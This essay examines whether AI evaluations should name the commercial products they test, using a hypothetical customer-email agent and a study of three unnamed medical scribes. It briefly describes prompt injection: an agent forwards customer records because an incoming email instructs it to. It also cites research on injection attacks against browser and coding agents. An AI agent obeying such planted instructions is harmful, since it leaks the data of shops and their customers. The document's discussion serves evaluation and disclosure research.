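# Reporting failures of commercial AI systems without naming them

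## What an evaluation can disclose, and what "offline" means

Researchers, public institutes and companies test commercial AI systems by running them on a fixed set of tasks and counting the failures. Some publish the count without naming the product. Their reasons range from fairness to the vendor (the company that sells or serves the system) to clauses in the vendor's licence. This mainly hurts buyers, who can do little with a failure rate if they don't know which product it describes. The stakes are higher with AI agents, systems that act for their users by browsing, sending messages or changing files, because an agent's mistakes can affect people who never chose to use it.

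Suppose a research group subscribes to an agent that answers customer email for online shops. The group gives it 100 stored tasks, each with a mock inbox, a mock customer database and an instruction. The agent fails 30 of them. In some, it writes to the wrong customer; in others, it promises a refund the shop does not offer; and in a few, it forwards customer records because an incoming email contained an instruction to do so. No real customer receives any of these messages. The group's paper gives a failure rate of 30% for "Agent B".

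An unnamed result is a published result for a real product that the authors identify only by a label or include only in a group figure. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used letters as labels for three medical note-taking products in *One note in three*, and the UK government's AI institute has used colours.

### What the group tested and how it counted

"Agent B" refers to more than a language model. The system under test is the whole product as the group used it: the model, its settings, the email tools that the vendor connected to it, and the serving route, meaning the company and servers that ran it. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, a benchmark from the enterprise software firm Iterate.ai, give a formal version. They write a system under test as

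*S* = ⟨*m*, *r*, *p*, *e*, Ω, *T*, *C*, *H*⟩

where *m* is the model and its exact revision, *r* the serving route, *p* the numerical precision at which the servers run the model, *e* the reasoning-effort setting, Ω the observed limits on context, answer length, images and tool calls, *T* the tools, *C* the required output format and *H* the test software. Two systems that differ only in *r* count as different systems, and the score of one does not transfer to the other.

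The researchers ran the same 128 tasks on the same model weights through two companies' services, and the model scored 26.12 on one and 62.25 on the other. They later found that the first service rejected requests with more than four images, although the test called for up to thirteen, and that the second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (word fragments) despite advertising a maximum of 262,144. A failure attributed to a model can therefore come from the product that serves it.

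The raw outputs are the text, files or action logs that the system produced during the test. For Agent B they are 100 logs, including the email to the wrong customer.

The instrument is everything that turns those logs into the number 30: tasks, prompts, judges, rules and code. Agent B's instrument includes the mock inboxes, the rule that a reply to the wrong address counts as a failure, and whatever person or model reads each log and decides. (*H* in the formula above belongs to the tester and not to the vendor, so it fits better here.)

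The same outputs can get different results when the evaluation method changes. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on WMT, an annual machine translation competition, which scored translations first with automatic metrics and then with human evaluators. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in all but one language pair under the automatic metrics, but the human evaluators placed it considerably below the best systems.

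Smaller disagreements also matter. In *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone-operating agents for older adults, the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.08% of one agent's results. At that rate, about seven of Agent B's 100 verdicts would be open to dispute, and human reviewers might have counted anywhere from 23 to 37 failures. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors for agent behaviour, even labels that were correct under the detector's own rule sometimes gave an incomplete or misleading description of what the agent had done.

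### Flaws and vulnerabilities

A flaw is any behaviour of an AI system that causes harm, risks causing harm, or violates the system's stated purpose, whether or not an attacker is involved. Agent B's invented refund is a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit against the system's users or owners. The forwarded customer records suggest a vulnerability, because anyone who can email the shop can try the same trick.

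Published definitions make this distinction less clearly. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the software security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the term as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps much of the CERT/CC wording for "flaw" but widens the policy to include safety and other undesirable effects. It treats "flaw" as the broadest category. Its definitions of "vulnerability" and "hazard" are nearly identical. Both are conditions that may lead to an incident, and the terms differ mainly in which profession uses them.

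The distinction affects where researchers can report a failure. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI failures. Four were forms run by AI developers, and three of those accepted only vulnerabilities. A researcher would know where to report the planted email, but it is much less clear where to report the refund that the shop never offered.

### What an offline test removes, and what it leaves

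An offline evaluation here means a test on stored or simulated tasks that touches no real users and no third party's live systems. The test of Agent B is offline in this sense, although some researchers would classify it differently. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) uses "offline" for static datasets prepared in advance and "online" for simulations that react to the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly classifies saved copies of web pages as offline and working websites built for testing as online. That usage suits a discussion of test design, but for disclosure it matters more whether anything the agent does can reach a person or a system outside the test.

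*AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of how agents handle private information, shows how researchers can arrange this. The agent works with and can write to six running services, which sit in isolated software containers with no outbound network connection. The records are synthetic, so any salary or diagnosis the agent discloses belongs to no real person. The researchers tear everything down after each task.

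Some benchmarks mix the two approaches. In *ElderBench*, agents carry out 130 tasks on live phone apps. The researchers score another 119 offline, against maps of the correct steps built from human demonstrations. The offline tasks include payment, messaging and ride-hailing, where a wrong tap in a live app could spend someone's money or send someone a message.

So an offline test removes the danger to bystanders while it is running, but the vendor's servers usually still process every task, and its terms of service may still apply. The test also doesn't change the product. Agent B is on sale on the day the paper appears, and unless the vendor has changed something, shops are using an agent with the same flaws to handle their inboxes.

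The failure rate those shops will see is much less certain, because sampling alone leaves a wide range. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government AI testers, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A similar calculation puts Agent B's failure rate between roughly 22% and 40% on tasks of the same kind.

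Live tasks may differ in kind from those in an offline evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026) points out that benchmark builders tend to take tasks from finished work, such as resolved software issues or archived web sessions, where the requirements are already clear. It instead uses 94 tasks collected from seven companies and keeps their ambiguity; the best agent configuration averaged 64.41. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which studies chatbot engagement, argues that an offline measure can guide decisions only if someone has measured its relation to live outcomes, and it checks its own against later experiments on real users. The 30% should therefore not be read as a forecast for any particular shop. The individual logs are stronger evidence, since one log of Agent B forwarding customer records is enough to show that the product can do it.

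An offline test can also produce material that is dangerous to publish. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) attacked browser agents through a self-hosted page that listed fictitious operators and was kept off the public web. It still treated the attack as a vulnerability and notified the vendors before releasing any materials. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) also ran its experiment offline, with mock tools that executed no commands, but it published the live attack texts as found. Those texts were already public, and the researchers thought developers needed them for testing. Both studies were offline, so the setting cannot explain why only one held material back.

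### Four decisions about disclosure

The group that tested Agent B has to decide whether to name the product, release its outputs, release the instrument, and tell the vendor first. These decisions are easy to confuse, partly because ethics sections tend to cover them in a single paragraph. A sentence such as "we anonymised the agent in line with responsible disclosure" covers only the decision about naming, though it can seem to cover all four, and the reason it gives is about telling the vendor first.

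Naming means giving enough detail to identify the system under test. ISED asks evaluators to state the model or system, its version and its settings. Authors can also name part of a system. For example, Stenstrom and colleagues give the model in one row of their results but not the company that served it.

Many published results name the system tested but don't include its outputs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources that claimed a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had released the item-by-item results that an outsider would need to check the claim, although the files would have taken up only a few megabytes. Three had released such results, but only for other tests.

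When authors withhold outputs, their reasons often have nothing to do with the vendor's reputation. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) publishes verdicts and content hashes (digital fingerprints of files) but not the code the agents wrote, to avoid relicensing other people's work or leaking benchmark solutions into training data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) withholds raw logs that contain personal information and releases the metadata and detector outputs instead.

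Evaluators can publish a test without publishing its raw results. The *AgentPrivArena* release includes the evaluation code and service configuration but not the raw experimental results. Evaluators can also withhold some of the test data, which ISED recommends because a developer who trains a model on published tasks makes the test useless for that model.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports a flaw privately to the vendor, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period, called the embargo. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses that term when the finder sets the timetable and "coordinated disclosure" when the finder and the vendor negotiate it. The practice comes from software security, where it is about 30 years old according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which proposes extending it from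 vulnerabilities to AI flaws in general. The vendor may also be given a right of reply, which is a chance to see and answer the findings before publication. This lets the vendor dispute the result, whereas an embargo gives it time to repair the product.

The table sets out how four studies and one policy handled these decisions.

| Study or policy | Names the product? | Releases raw outputs? | Releases the instrument? | Tells the vendor first? |
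|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | No, letters only | No | Yes, in full | No notice in the ethics statement |
| Stenstrom and colleagues | Yes, except one serving company | No | Protocol and code, not the tasks | No |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Language models yes, three online services no | Yes | Yes, with human judgments | Entrants submitted their own systems |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | Not specified in the ethics statement | Not specified in the ethics statement | Judge prompt at once, full attack set later | Yes, with a 90-day embargo |
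| ISED | Yes, with version and settings | No general rule | Methods yes, some test data no | Fuller findings for developers, no set order |

The first and third rows both involve commercial products identified only by labels, but the products' outputs were handled in nearly opposite ways. Fox and colleagues kept the products' notes private, while Kocmi and colleagues published every translation, including those from the three services they had masked. Stenstrom and colleagues named nearly everything and told no vendor in advance.

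Publishing logs can still undermine the decision to withhold a system's name. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that single responses were enough to identify the system that wrote them, so Agent B's logs may reveal which system it is.

### Other kinds of anonymity

Papers use "anonymous" for several unrelated practices, and the WMT competition involved three of them. Kocmi and colleagues masked three public translation services as ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and ONLINE-W. They pseudonymised private conversations that users of a Czech translation tool had agreed to share. They also hid the entrants' names on the leaderboard during the submission period, so that nobody could publish rankings based on the automatic scores too early.

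The result is unnamed only because the three services are masked. Pseudonymising the conversations is a separate step, justified by the privacy of the people in them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* describes masking usernames and replacing leaked credentials with a placeholder, and discusses under a separate heading whether publishing attacks on named software projects would draw attention to weak spots. Agent B's vendor put Agent B on the market, unlike a person whose message ends up in a dataset, so withholding its name needs a justification other than personal privacy.

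Anonymity in peer review applies to the authors, so that reviewers don't know whose work they are judging. It normally ends when the paper appears under the authors' names. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tells authors in its checklist to preserve anonymity when they explain ethical matters. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) includes a copy of the checklist. A researcher who reports a flaw may also want to stay anonymous, for example because they fear the vendor's reaction. Only three of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow this.

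## One study in detail: three AI medical scribes tested and left unnamed

An AI medical scribe drafts a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient, and the doctor then has to check and sign it. Fox and colleagues at the evaluation company Composo posted *One note in three* on 31 August 2026. They tested three commercial scribes on the same consultations, counted the failures and called the products Scribe A, B and C. Only the instrument is public, so the study is a useful example of what readers can check without the names or the notes.

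### The consultations and the notes

The test used 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. Fifty-seven are recordings of UK clinicians with actors playing the patients, and 45 are simulated visits to US clinics. Fox and colleagues wrote scripts for the other 40. They planted details that scribes tend to get wrong in 30 of the scripts, and an author who didn't know about those details wrote the other ten as a comparison. Notes from both sets of scripts had fewer failures than notes from the recorded and simulated consultations, so the scripts did not inflate the result.

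Scribe A received each transcript through an API, a connection meant for software, and wrote two notes per consultation, each from a different template. Scribes B and C listened to the audio and wrote one note per consultation. The three products wrote 565 notes in total, with one consultation missing for A and B. None of them had a patient record to draw on.

The researchers collected most of the notes between 9 and 11 August 2026 and reused 121 from a pilot in June. None of the three products provided a version number, so even if the paper had named them, readers could identify the tested systems only by brand and test date.

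### From 13,678 candidates to 618 findings

The researchers began counting errors with a deliberately wide search, in which Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one kind of failure, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and in the last it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors. The same model then rated how important each one was. The researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated high or medium, and nobody checked the other 7,780.

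Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then reviewed each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript. They were told to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible, and to refute it when in doubt. They agreed to reject 4,663 candidates and keep 423. They split on 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, for a total of 618 verified findings.

Those findings appear in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval, 27.0% to 35.6%). The share of notes is safer to rely on than the number of findings, because several passes could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings come from about 265 distinct errors. The interval applies only to this mix of consultations, because the rate ranged from 13.5% on the ten scripts without planted traps to 43.4% on the UK recordings.

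The largest group of findings (111) concerns allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, yet Scribe B's note records an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. Another 93 concern invented names or sexes. In one, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Scribe A instead tended to leave out diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud.

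The study has no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so it can't show whether these scribes write worse notes than doctors do.

### How far the count can be trusted

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing what the models had decided. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The results are encouraging, but the samples were small, and the lower bounds of the 95% intervals are 77.3% and 75.8%.

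The researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians accepted all 13. Across both samples, the clinicians turned down one item in 46. The models' strict instruction may have led them to reject real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. Or clinicians who are asked to check a flag may tend to agree with it, which would make the 20 of 21 weaker evidence than it looks. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

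To test the effect of the review instruction, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates in 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings. The model had verified 9.3% of these candidates under the original instruction to refute them. It verified 79.0% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

The share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The reviewing model also mattered, and when GPT-5.5 alone reviewed the notes under the strict instruction, it found failures in 54.8% of them. With the same products, the title could therefore have been "one note in two" or very nearly "every note".

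There is no answer key to show which standard is right. But the lenient review kept all 134 findings that the full panel had verified in this sample, so the two standards differ only in how many additional findings they count. The strict figure is therefore useful as a minimum, provided that readers know it is one.

The scribe study probably misses errors of omission especially. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested whether models that grade clinical notes can spot a single planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Those scores don't transfer directly to the scribe study, where one pass searched specifically for omissions. Still, omissions make up only 23.1% of the scribe study's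 findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits with human reviewers, and the companion paper notes a likely undercount.

### Why the authors refuse to rank the products

The study does publish separate figures for each product, and at first sight they look like a league table.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Transcript | Audio | Audio | |
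| Notes | 282 | 141 | 142 | 565 |
| Verified findings per note | 0.454 | 1.525 | 1.937 | 1.094 |
| Notes with a verified failure | 21.3% | 40.4% | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Same, without invented identities | 18.4% | 33.3% | 38.7% | 27.3% |
| Same, without invented identities or dates | 18.4% | 31.9% | 30.3% | 24.8% |

Fox and colleagues give four reasons for not reading it that way. One is that the scribes did not all work from the same kind of input. Scribe A was given a written transcript, so it could not mishear a drug name, and its lower rate may be due more to that than to its being a better product.

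Scribe A also wrote twice as many notes as either competitor. For the ranking, this is the weakest of the reasons, because Scribe A's two templates had almost the same failure rate. It matters more for the headline figure, because half of the notes came from Scribe A, which had the fewest failures.

The ranking also depends on the review instruction. The share of candidates verified was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict instruction, but about 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, where Scribes B and C also changed places.

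The last reason concerns the missing patient records. In many clinics, software would already have filled in the patient's name and sex, and a scribe would know the date of the visit. The researchers therefore recalculated the rates without two kinds of failure, invented identities and invented calendar dates (a patient says "yesterday" and the note prints "August 9, 2026"). Scribe C produced 40 of the 44 findings about dates, so it gained most from the change. It moved from worst to second worst, and Scribe B became the worst. The gap between the two is far too small to mean anything in either version. The recalculated rates also don't predict how the scribes would perform in clinics with patient records, because a record might prevent only some of these failures.

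Together, these points mean the study can't show whether Scribe B or Scribe C is better. The case against ranking Scribe A first is weaker, because it has the lowest rate in every version of the table and under both review instructions. The remaining problem is that the products were not all given the same audio, which a new test could fix.

These warnings are also reasons against ranking the products, which is different from naming them. The researchers could have named all three and printed the same warnings beside the table. They write that they will not identify the products but give no separate reason. In another comparison of AI scribes, the researchers said that contractual limits kept them from interpreting results for specific vendors, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

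### What the authors released and what they kept

The public release contains all 618 findings, each with quotations from the transcript, the models' verdicts and, with one exception, a severity grade. It also includes the prompts, the model versions and the code for the whole pipeline. The authors withheld the text of the notes, the model logs and clinicians' review files that contain it, and the list that matches letters to products.

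The companion paper gives a contractual reason for withholding the notes. No patient privacy was at stake, but the three products' terms of service differ on whether anyone may republish their output. Fox and colleagues could have released only the notes that the terms allowed. They decided against it partly because anyone could then compare the vendors' terms with the gaps in the release and work out which letter belonged to which product.

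Removing the names took some work, because the researchers had not run the study anonymously and product names appeared in their file names and settings. A script now replaces the names with letters before release. It stops if it finds a product name or a passage copied from a withheld note anywhere in the files.

Outsiders can therefore check about half of each finding. They can look up the consultation in which the patient said "yesterday", but they have to trust the paper's report that the note printed a date. Omissions are even harder to check, because the claim is that something is missing from a note that nobody outside the study can read. The paper quotes short fragments of the notes, which helps with a handful of cases.

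Fox and colleagues admit that nobody can independently re-derive the figures for each product. The overall 31.3% has the same problem, because an outsider can redo the arithmetic from the released findings but can't review the original notes under a different standard, and the study's own experiment showed how much the standard matters.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. They build evaluation tools, and ZenML, a machine learning company that keeps a database of AI deployments, describes subtle errors in AI-written clinical notes as the core problem Composo addresses. A study that finds many such errors, and advises buyers to ask how vendors measure them, is good for that business. The authors disclose the interest, used none of their commercial products to produce the count, and made the instrument free. Sceptics can check the prompts and code for bias in the method,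 but they can't tell from these whether it was right about a particular note, and the only check of that from outside the company covers 16 items.

### What a buyer, a vendor and a replicator can do with the result

A hospital choosing between scribes can learn from the study that such products fail often, but not which ones to avoid. The companion paper warns against using any of its results to select or reject a scribe for clinical use.

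The list of failures is more useful to the hospital than the rates. During a trial, its staff can check whether a scribe invents examinations, alters doses or records planned tests as done. They can also ask the vendor for its error rate and the instrument used to measure it. NHS England already requires organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but the figure means little unless they know how it was measured. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor that advertised a 90.2% rate for capturing information but counted only major or critical gaps as defects.

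The hospital could also run the released pipeline on its own consultations. The model calls for all 565 notes cost about $530, but playing audio to a listening product takes as long as the consultations did. Real conversations would go to two outside AI companies, so the hospital would need data agreements first. It would also need a fairly large sample. The 115 notes in the instruction experiment gave a 95% interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products ten percentage points apart.

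Any scribe vendor, whether or not it suspects its product is Scribe B, can run the released consultations through that product and look for the same failures, which is enough to start repairs. The study mentions no right of reply, and a vendor can't easily contest the published figures because it has no access to the notes behind them and would have to identify itself to object in public.

A replicator with accounts for some scribes can generate new notes from the same consultations and count failures with the same prompts. If the rate is 20% instead of 31%, the cause will be hard to find. The replicator may have tested different products, or the vendors may have updated them since August 2026. The review panel might also give different results on a second run, and the authors ran it only once. A replication is therefore a poor test of the original figures. It would be more valuable as a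 new result for products that the replicator can name, if the vendors' terms permit it.

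## Whether naming a product singles it out unfairly

Fox and colleagues explain why they don't rank the three scribes, but not why they don't name them. Researchers who withhold names can appeal to fairness, because a named vendor may suffer for a failure that is common, badly measured or already fixed. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Researchers test whichever products are easy to get. The vendors of those products take the blame, while untested rivals escape it.
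2. The failure belongs to a whole class of systems and not to one vendor's implementation.
3. The measurement is too coarse to separate the products.
4. Products change, so a named result keeps circulating after it has stopped being true.
5. The authors may compete with the vendors or depend on them.

On this argument, naming products singles out some vendors unfairly, so authors should publish the failures without the names. Each premise holds for some studies, but most of the premises support a smaller step than anonymity, such as dating the result or not ranking the products.

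### Premise 1: the tested products are a convenience sample

A research group may pick a product because it has an API, a free trial or a licence that permits testing. *The Menlo Report* (2012), a US framework for ethics in computer research, tells researchers not to target populations "for the sake of convenience or expediency". That rule is about people, but a vendor could similarly complain that researchers chose its product because it was easy to test.

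An audit of facial analysis services shows that a company may lack a bad audit result only because no one has audited its product. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai and named all three. Earlier public audits had covered gender classification by Microsoft and Amazon but not by Clarifai. On that task, the gap in accuracy between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces was 0.13 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.25 for Amazon and 11.69 for Clarifai. Microsoft and Amazon had updated their services since the earlier audits, so these figures don't show which company was worst at the time of those audits.

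One objection to calling this unfair is that a vendor is responsible for its own product. A restaurant that fails a hygiene inspection can't complain that the inspector hasn't been next door yet. The restaurant might reply that its customers will now eat next door, where the kitchen could be dirtier. Naming an AI product carries the same risk, which grows when researchers test only a few products in a large market.

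Withholding the names doesn't fix a sample of products chosen for convenience, though. It would help more to state how the authors chose the products and which major rivals they left out. Raji and colleagues, for example, chose services that offered the widest range of facial analysis tasks, a criterion connected to the research question.

A study can also avoid the sampling problem and still withhold names. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) examined public internet records for every operator in a category that Chilean law defines, so it singled nobody out, and it named none of them. It was meant to support a regulatory change covering all the operators, and names would have added little to that. Names would be more useful to a buyer choosing among several products.

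### Premise 2: the failure belongs to the class

Naming one vendor seems arbitrary if every email agent obeys instructions planted in incoming messages. But a test of one product can't show that the problem is general; that takes evidence from several products, preferably ones that don't share a model or other important parts.

The scribe study supports the premise that products share the same failures in some cases and contradicts it in others. All three products invented patients' names or sexes (10 findings for Scribe A, 45 for B and 38 for C) and recorded planned investigations as already done. But all 53 findings in the group about dropped diagnoses came from Scribe A, and Fox and colleagues attribute them to that product's note format. A buyer of Scribe A would want to know about that problem, and the other two vendors have no reason to share the blame for it.

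Even the shared failures may not be common to all AI scribes. Three vendors might buy their language model from the same supplier, in which case the fault could lie with the model. Readers can't look into this if the products are identified only by letters.

A defender of anonymity can still argue that when a failure is widespread, naming three products makes the others look better than they are. How much this matters depends on what readers infer about untested products.

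### Ten products, three of them tested

Suppose ten email agents are on sale. A group tests three of them on the same 100 tasks, and each fails about 30. A shop that uses one of the ten reads the group's paper and wants to know whether its own agent fails about as often.

If the paper names the products, a shop using one of the tested agents learns how it performs, at least on tasks of this kind. The shop can read the logs of the failures, question the vendor and stop the agent from sending refunds without approval. A shop using an untested agent learns that nobody has checked its product, and has to guess how it would perform from the results for the other three.

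If the paper withholds the names, each shop has to guess whether its agent was one of the three tested. Suppose each shop considers all ten agents equally likely to have been tested, and let *q* be the chance that an untested agent fails as often as the tested ones. The probability that the shop's agent was tested is 0.3, and the probability that it wasn't is 0.7, so the chance that it fails this often is 0.3 + 0.7*q*.

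| Chance that an untested agent fails as often (*q*) | Names withheld, any shop | Names published, tested agent | Names published, untested agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 86% | 100% | 80% |

(The 100% ignores the sampling error in each tested agent's result.)

The right row depends on how the group chose its three products. Suppose it drew them at random, and the shop initially thought that any number of the ten products, from none to all, was equally likely to fail this often. If all three do, the chance that the next product does too is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. This calculation doesn't apply to a convenience sample, because the three products with a free trial may be better or worse than the rest. The shop then has to choose *q* by judgment.

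In the bottom row, the failure is largely common to the whole class of products, so names make little difference to a shop with an untested agent. It would put the chance that its agent fails at 86% without names and 80% with them. In the top row, the failure is mostly particular to the tested products, and leaving out the names does much more harm. Readers then put the chance of failure at 44% for every vendor's product, when the evidence supports 20% for the seven untested products and 100% for the three that failed.

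Both policies can therefore be unfair. Publishing the names gives the seven untested vendors an undeserved advantage only if readers mistake "not tested" for "passed", and the paper can warn against that in a sentence. Withholding the names spreads suspicion to the seven even when readers reason correctly, because they lack the information that would dispel it.

An untested vendor can't easily clear itself either. It can tell customers that it was not in the study, but a tested vendor can falsely say the same, and only the researchers know which one is telling the truth. If they confirm the denials of all seven untested vendors, they also reveal the three they tested.

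Some researchers worry about suspicion spreading this way. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) found that AI assistants running without web search fabricated referrals to local services. Its ethics statement acknowledges that this finding could erode trust in AI assistants "beyond what the evidence supports", and limits the finding to the configurations, domains and period audited. Readers can apply that limit only if they know which configurations were audited.

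### Premise 3: the measurement cannot separate the products

This premise is often true. If one agent fails 28 of 100 tasks and another fails 33, a ranking of the two mostly reflects noise, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in the second agent's favor to 18 points in the first's.

The scribe study has the same difficulty with Scribes B and C. The 95% interval for the share of notes with a verified failure is 32.6% to 48.9% for Scribe B and 33.8% to 50.0% for Scribe C, which is almost the same range. Scribe A's interval, 16.0% to 27.0%, lies below both, but Scribe A had the advantage of a written transcript.

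These are good reasons not to rank the products, but naming them is a separate matter. Scribe B's notes contained a verified failure in 57 of 141 cases. That is true however Scribe C performed, and it is just as useful to a hospital that uses Scribe B. The uncertainty about each product's own rate is a reason to print the interval.

Readers may rank the products anyway, since a journalist or a rival's sales team can sort any table that lists names with percentages. Authors worried about this can leave out the rates and list the kinds of failure each named product showed, with an example of each. This would lose some detail, but a hospital could still learn that its AI scribe records examinations that never happened. Fox and colleagues replace the product names with letters but still publish separate rates. Their table can also be sorted, though only insiders who know which product each letter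 stands for can use it against a competitor.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is workable to name products without ranking them. Its catalogue of 487 disclosed events involving AI agents names products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and gives each record a confidence label. It distinguishes failures that harmed someone from failures that researchers only demonstrated. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from the catalogue because it has no information on how often people use each product. However, naming products was easier for them than it would be for a group with new results, because every event was already public.

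### Premise 4: the product changes and the result stays

A vendor may fix a flaw a week after publication and still be associated with the old result three years later. Giving dates and version numbers addresses much of this complaint. Raji and colleagues state that all their results are as of October 2019, and a claim dated this way stays true even if the services improve.

Vendors don't always supply the version, as the scribe study found. According to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) in *Position*, evaluators need the exact version to know whether the system they tested is the one on sale, but vendors may prefer to obscure it, partly because a precise description could reveal design details to competitors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A vendor that refuses to provide even this identifier has weaker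 grounds for complaint when a paper can identify its product only by name and date.

Readers may remember which product failed but not when it was tested. Printing "tested in October 2026" in small type won't stop someone from repeating the headline in 2029. But a vendor whose product is named can announce that it has fixed the failure and invite anyone to rerun the test. If the test materials are public, other researchers can rerun it without an invitation.

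Unnamed results also go out of date, and outsiders can't tell when because they don't know which products to recheck. If all three scribe vendors fixed their products tomorrow, people would still quote "one note in three" as a statement about AI scribes. The outdated figure would then count against every vendor, including those whose products were never in the test.

### Premise 5: the authors may have a stake

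A company that tests its competitors' products has a reason to find failures in them. Withholding the names weakens this incentive, because the company gains less from criticising "System B" than from criticising a named rival. It doesn't remove the incentive, since the company can still name its own product and show that it performs better than three anonymous ones.

Naming companies also helps readers examine a conflict of interest. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to look for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, including those three companies' own. The paper declares this conflict and names the companies it reports on, so readers can look up its findings about the three that built the models. If it had replaced the names with letters, readers would have known about the conflict but not which findings it involved.

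Readers of the scribe study know that its authors sell evaluation tools, but they can't check whether any of the three vendors is a customer or a competitor. Naming the vendors would have let outsiders look for such ties, though none of this is evidence of bias.

A conflict of interest can also lead an author to leave a vendor's name out, because the author may need the vendor's funding or continued access. When authors have a stake, independent checks of the raw outputs protect against bias better than anonymous labels do.

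### Whether a company can claim the protection of a research subject

The rules that led researchers to routinely conceal the identity of the people they study were a response to abuses of people, though it may seem natural to extend the practice to companies. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), the companion to the Menlo Report, traces these rules to Nazi medical experiments and to the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld syphilis treatment from Black men in Alabama. After the press exposed that study in 1972, the United States set up a national commission, which produced the Belmont Report in 1979.

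The Belmont Report has three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent and protection for those who can't decide for themselves. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm and weigh risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and receives its benefits, and how researchers choose their subjects. The Menlo Report applies all three to computer research and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest, which includes openness about methods and results.

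A company is not a human subject under the US regulations based on Belmont, which define one as "a living individual" about whom a researcher obtains certain data. The Menlo working group looked beyond research subjects to anyone whom a study might harm, but wrote that companies "may warrant different consideration" from individuals. Bailey and colleagues accept that a corporation can be a research subject as a "legal person". They add that any harm will probably reach the people who own, operate or use the technology. On this view, a vendor's claim to protection depends on what happens to those people.

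A patient may refuse consent to a blood test for any reason, because it is the patient's body. If a vendor had the same right, it could veto criticism of a product it sells to the public, and its customers would bear the risk.

Harm to a vendor still counts under beneficence. The Menlo Report lists damage to reputation and finances among the harms that researchers should consider, and a false accusation could put a small company's employees out of work. But researchers also have to count harm to users. Bailey and colleagues classify end users as "primary stakeholders", the people the research ultimately affects, and vendors as "key stakeholders", who can influence whether it succeeds. For Agent B, the primary stakeholders would include the shops and probably their customers, whose records the agent forwarded.

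The justice principle supports the complaint about convenience samples, but it also applies to the untested vendors and to buyers who must repeat a test someone has already run. These arguments don't settle every case. Two researchers quoted in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) describe the Menlo Report as "rather old" but also the "baseline thing". *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) criticises the report for ignoring hard questions, including how to manage vulnerability disclosure.

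The claim to anonymity is stronger the more closely a name identifies a particular person. The study of AI recommendations matched local providers with public records of misconduct and quality ratings, and it published only group figures so that no doctor or firm would appear beside a damaging record out of context. The study was auditing the AI systems that recommended these providers, so the providers were bystanders. A vendor whose own product failed the test has a weaker claim, though a lone developer with a small free tool may deserve more care than a large company.

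### Fairness to vendors and fear of them

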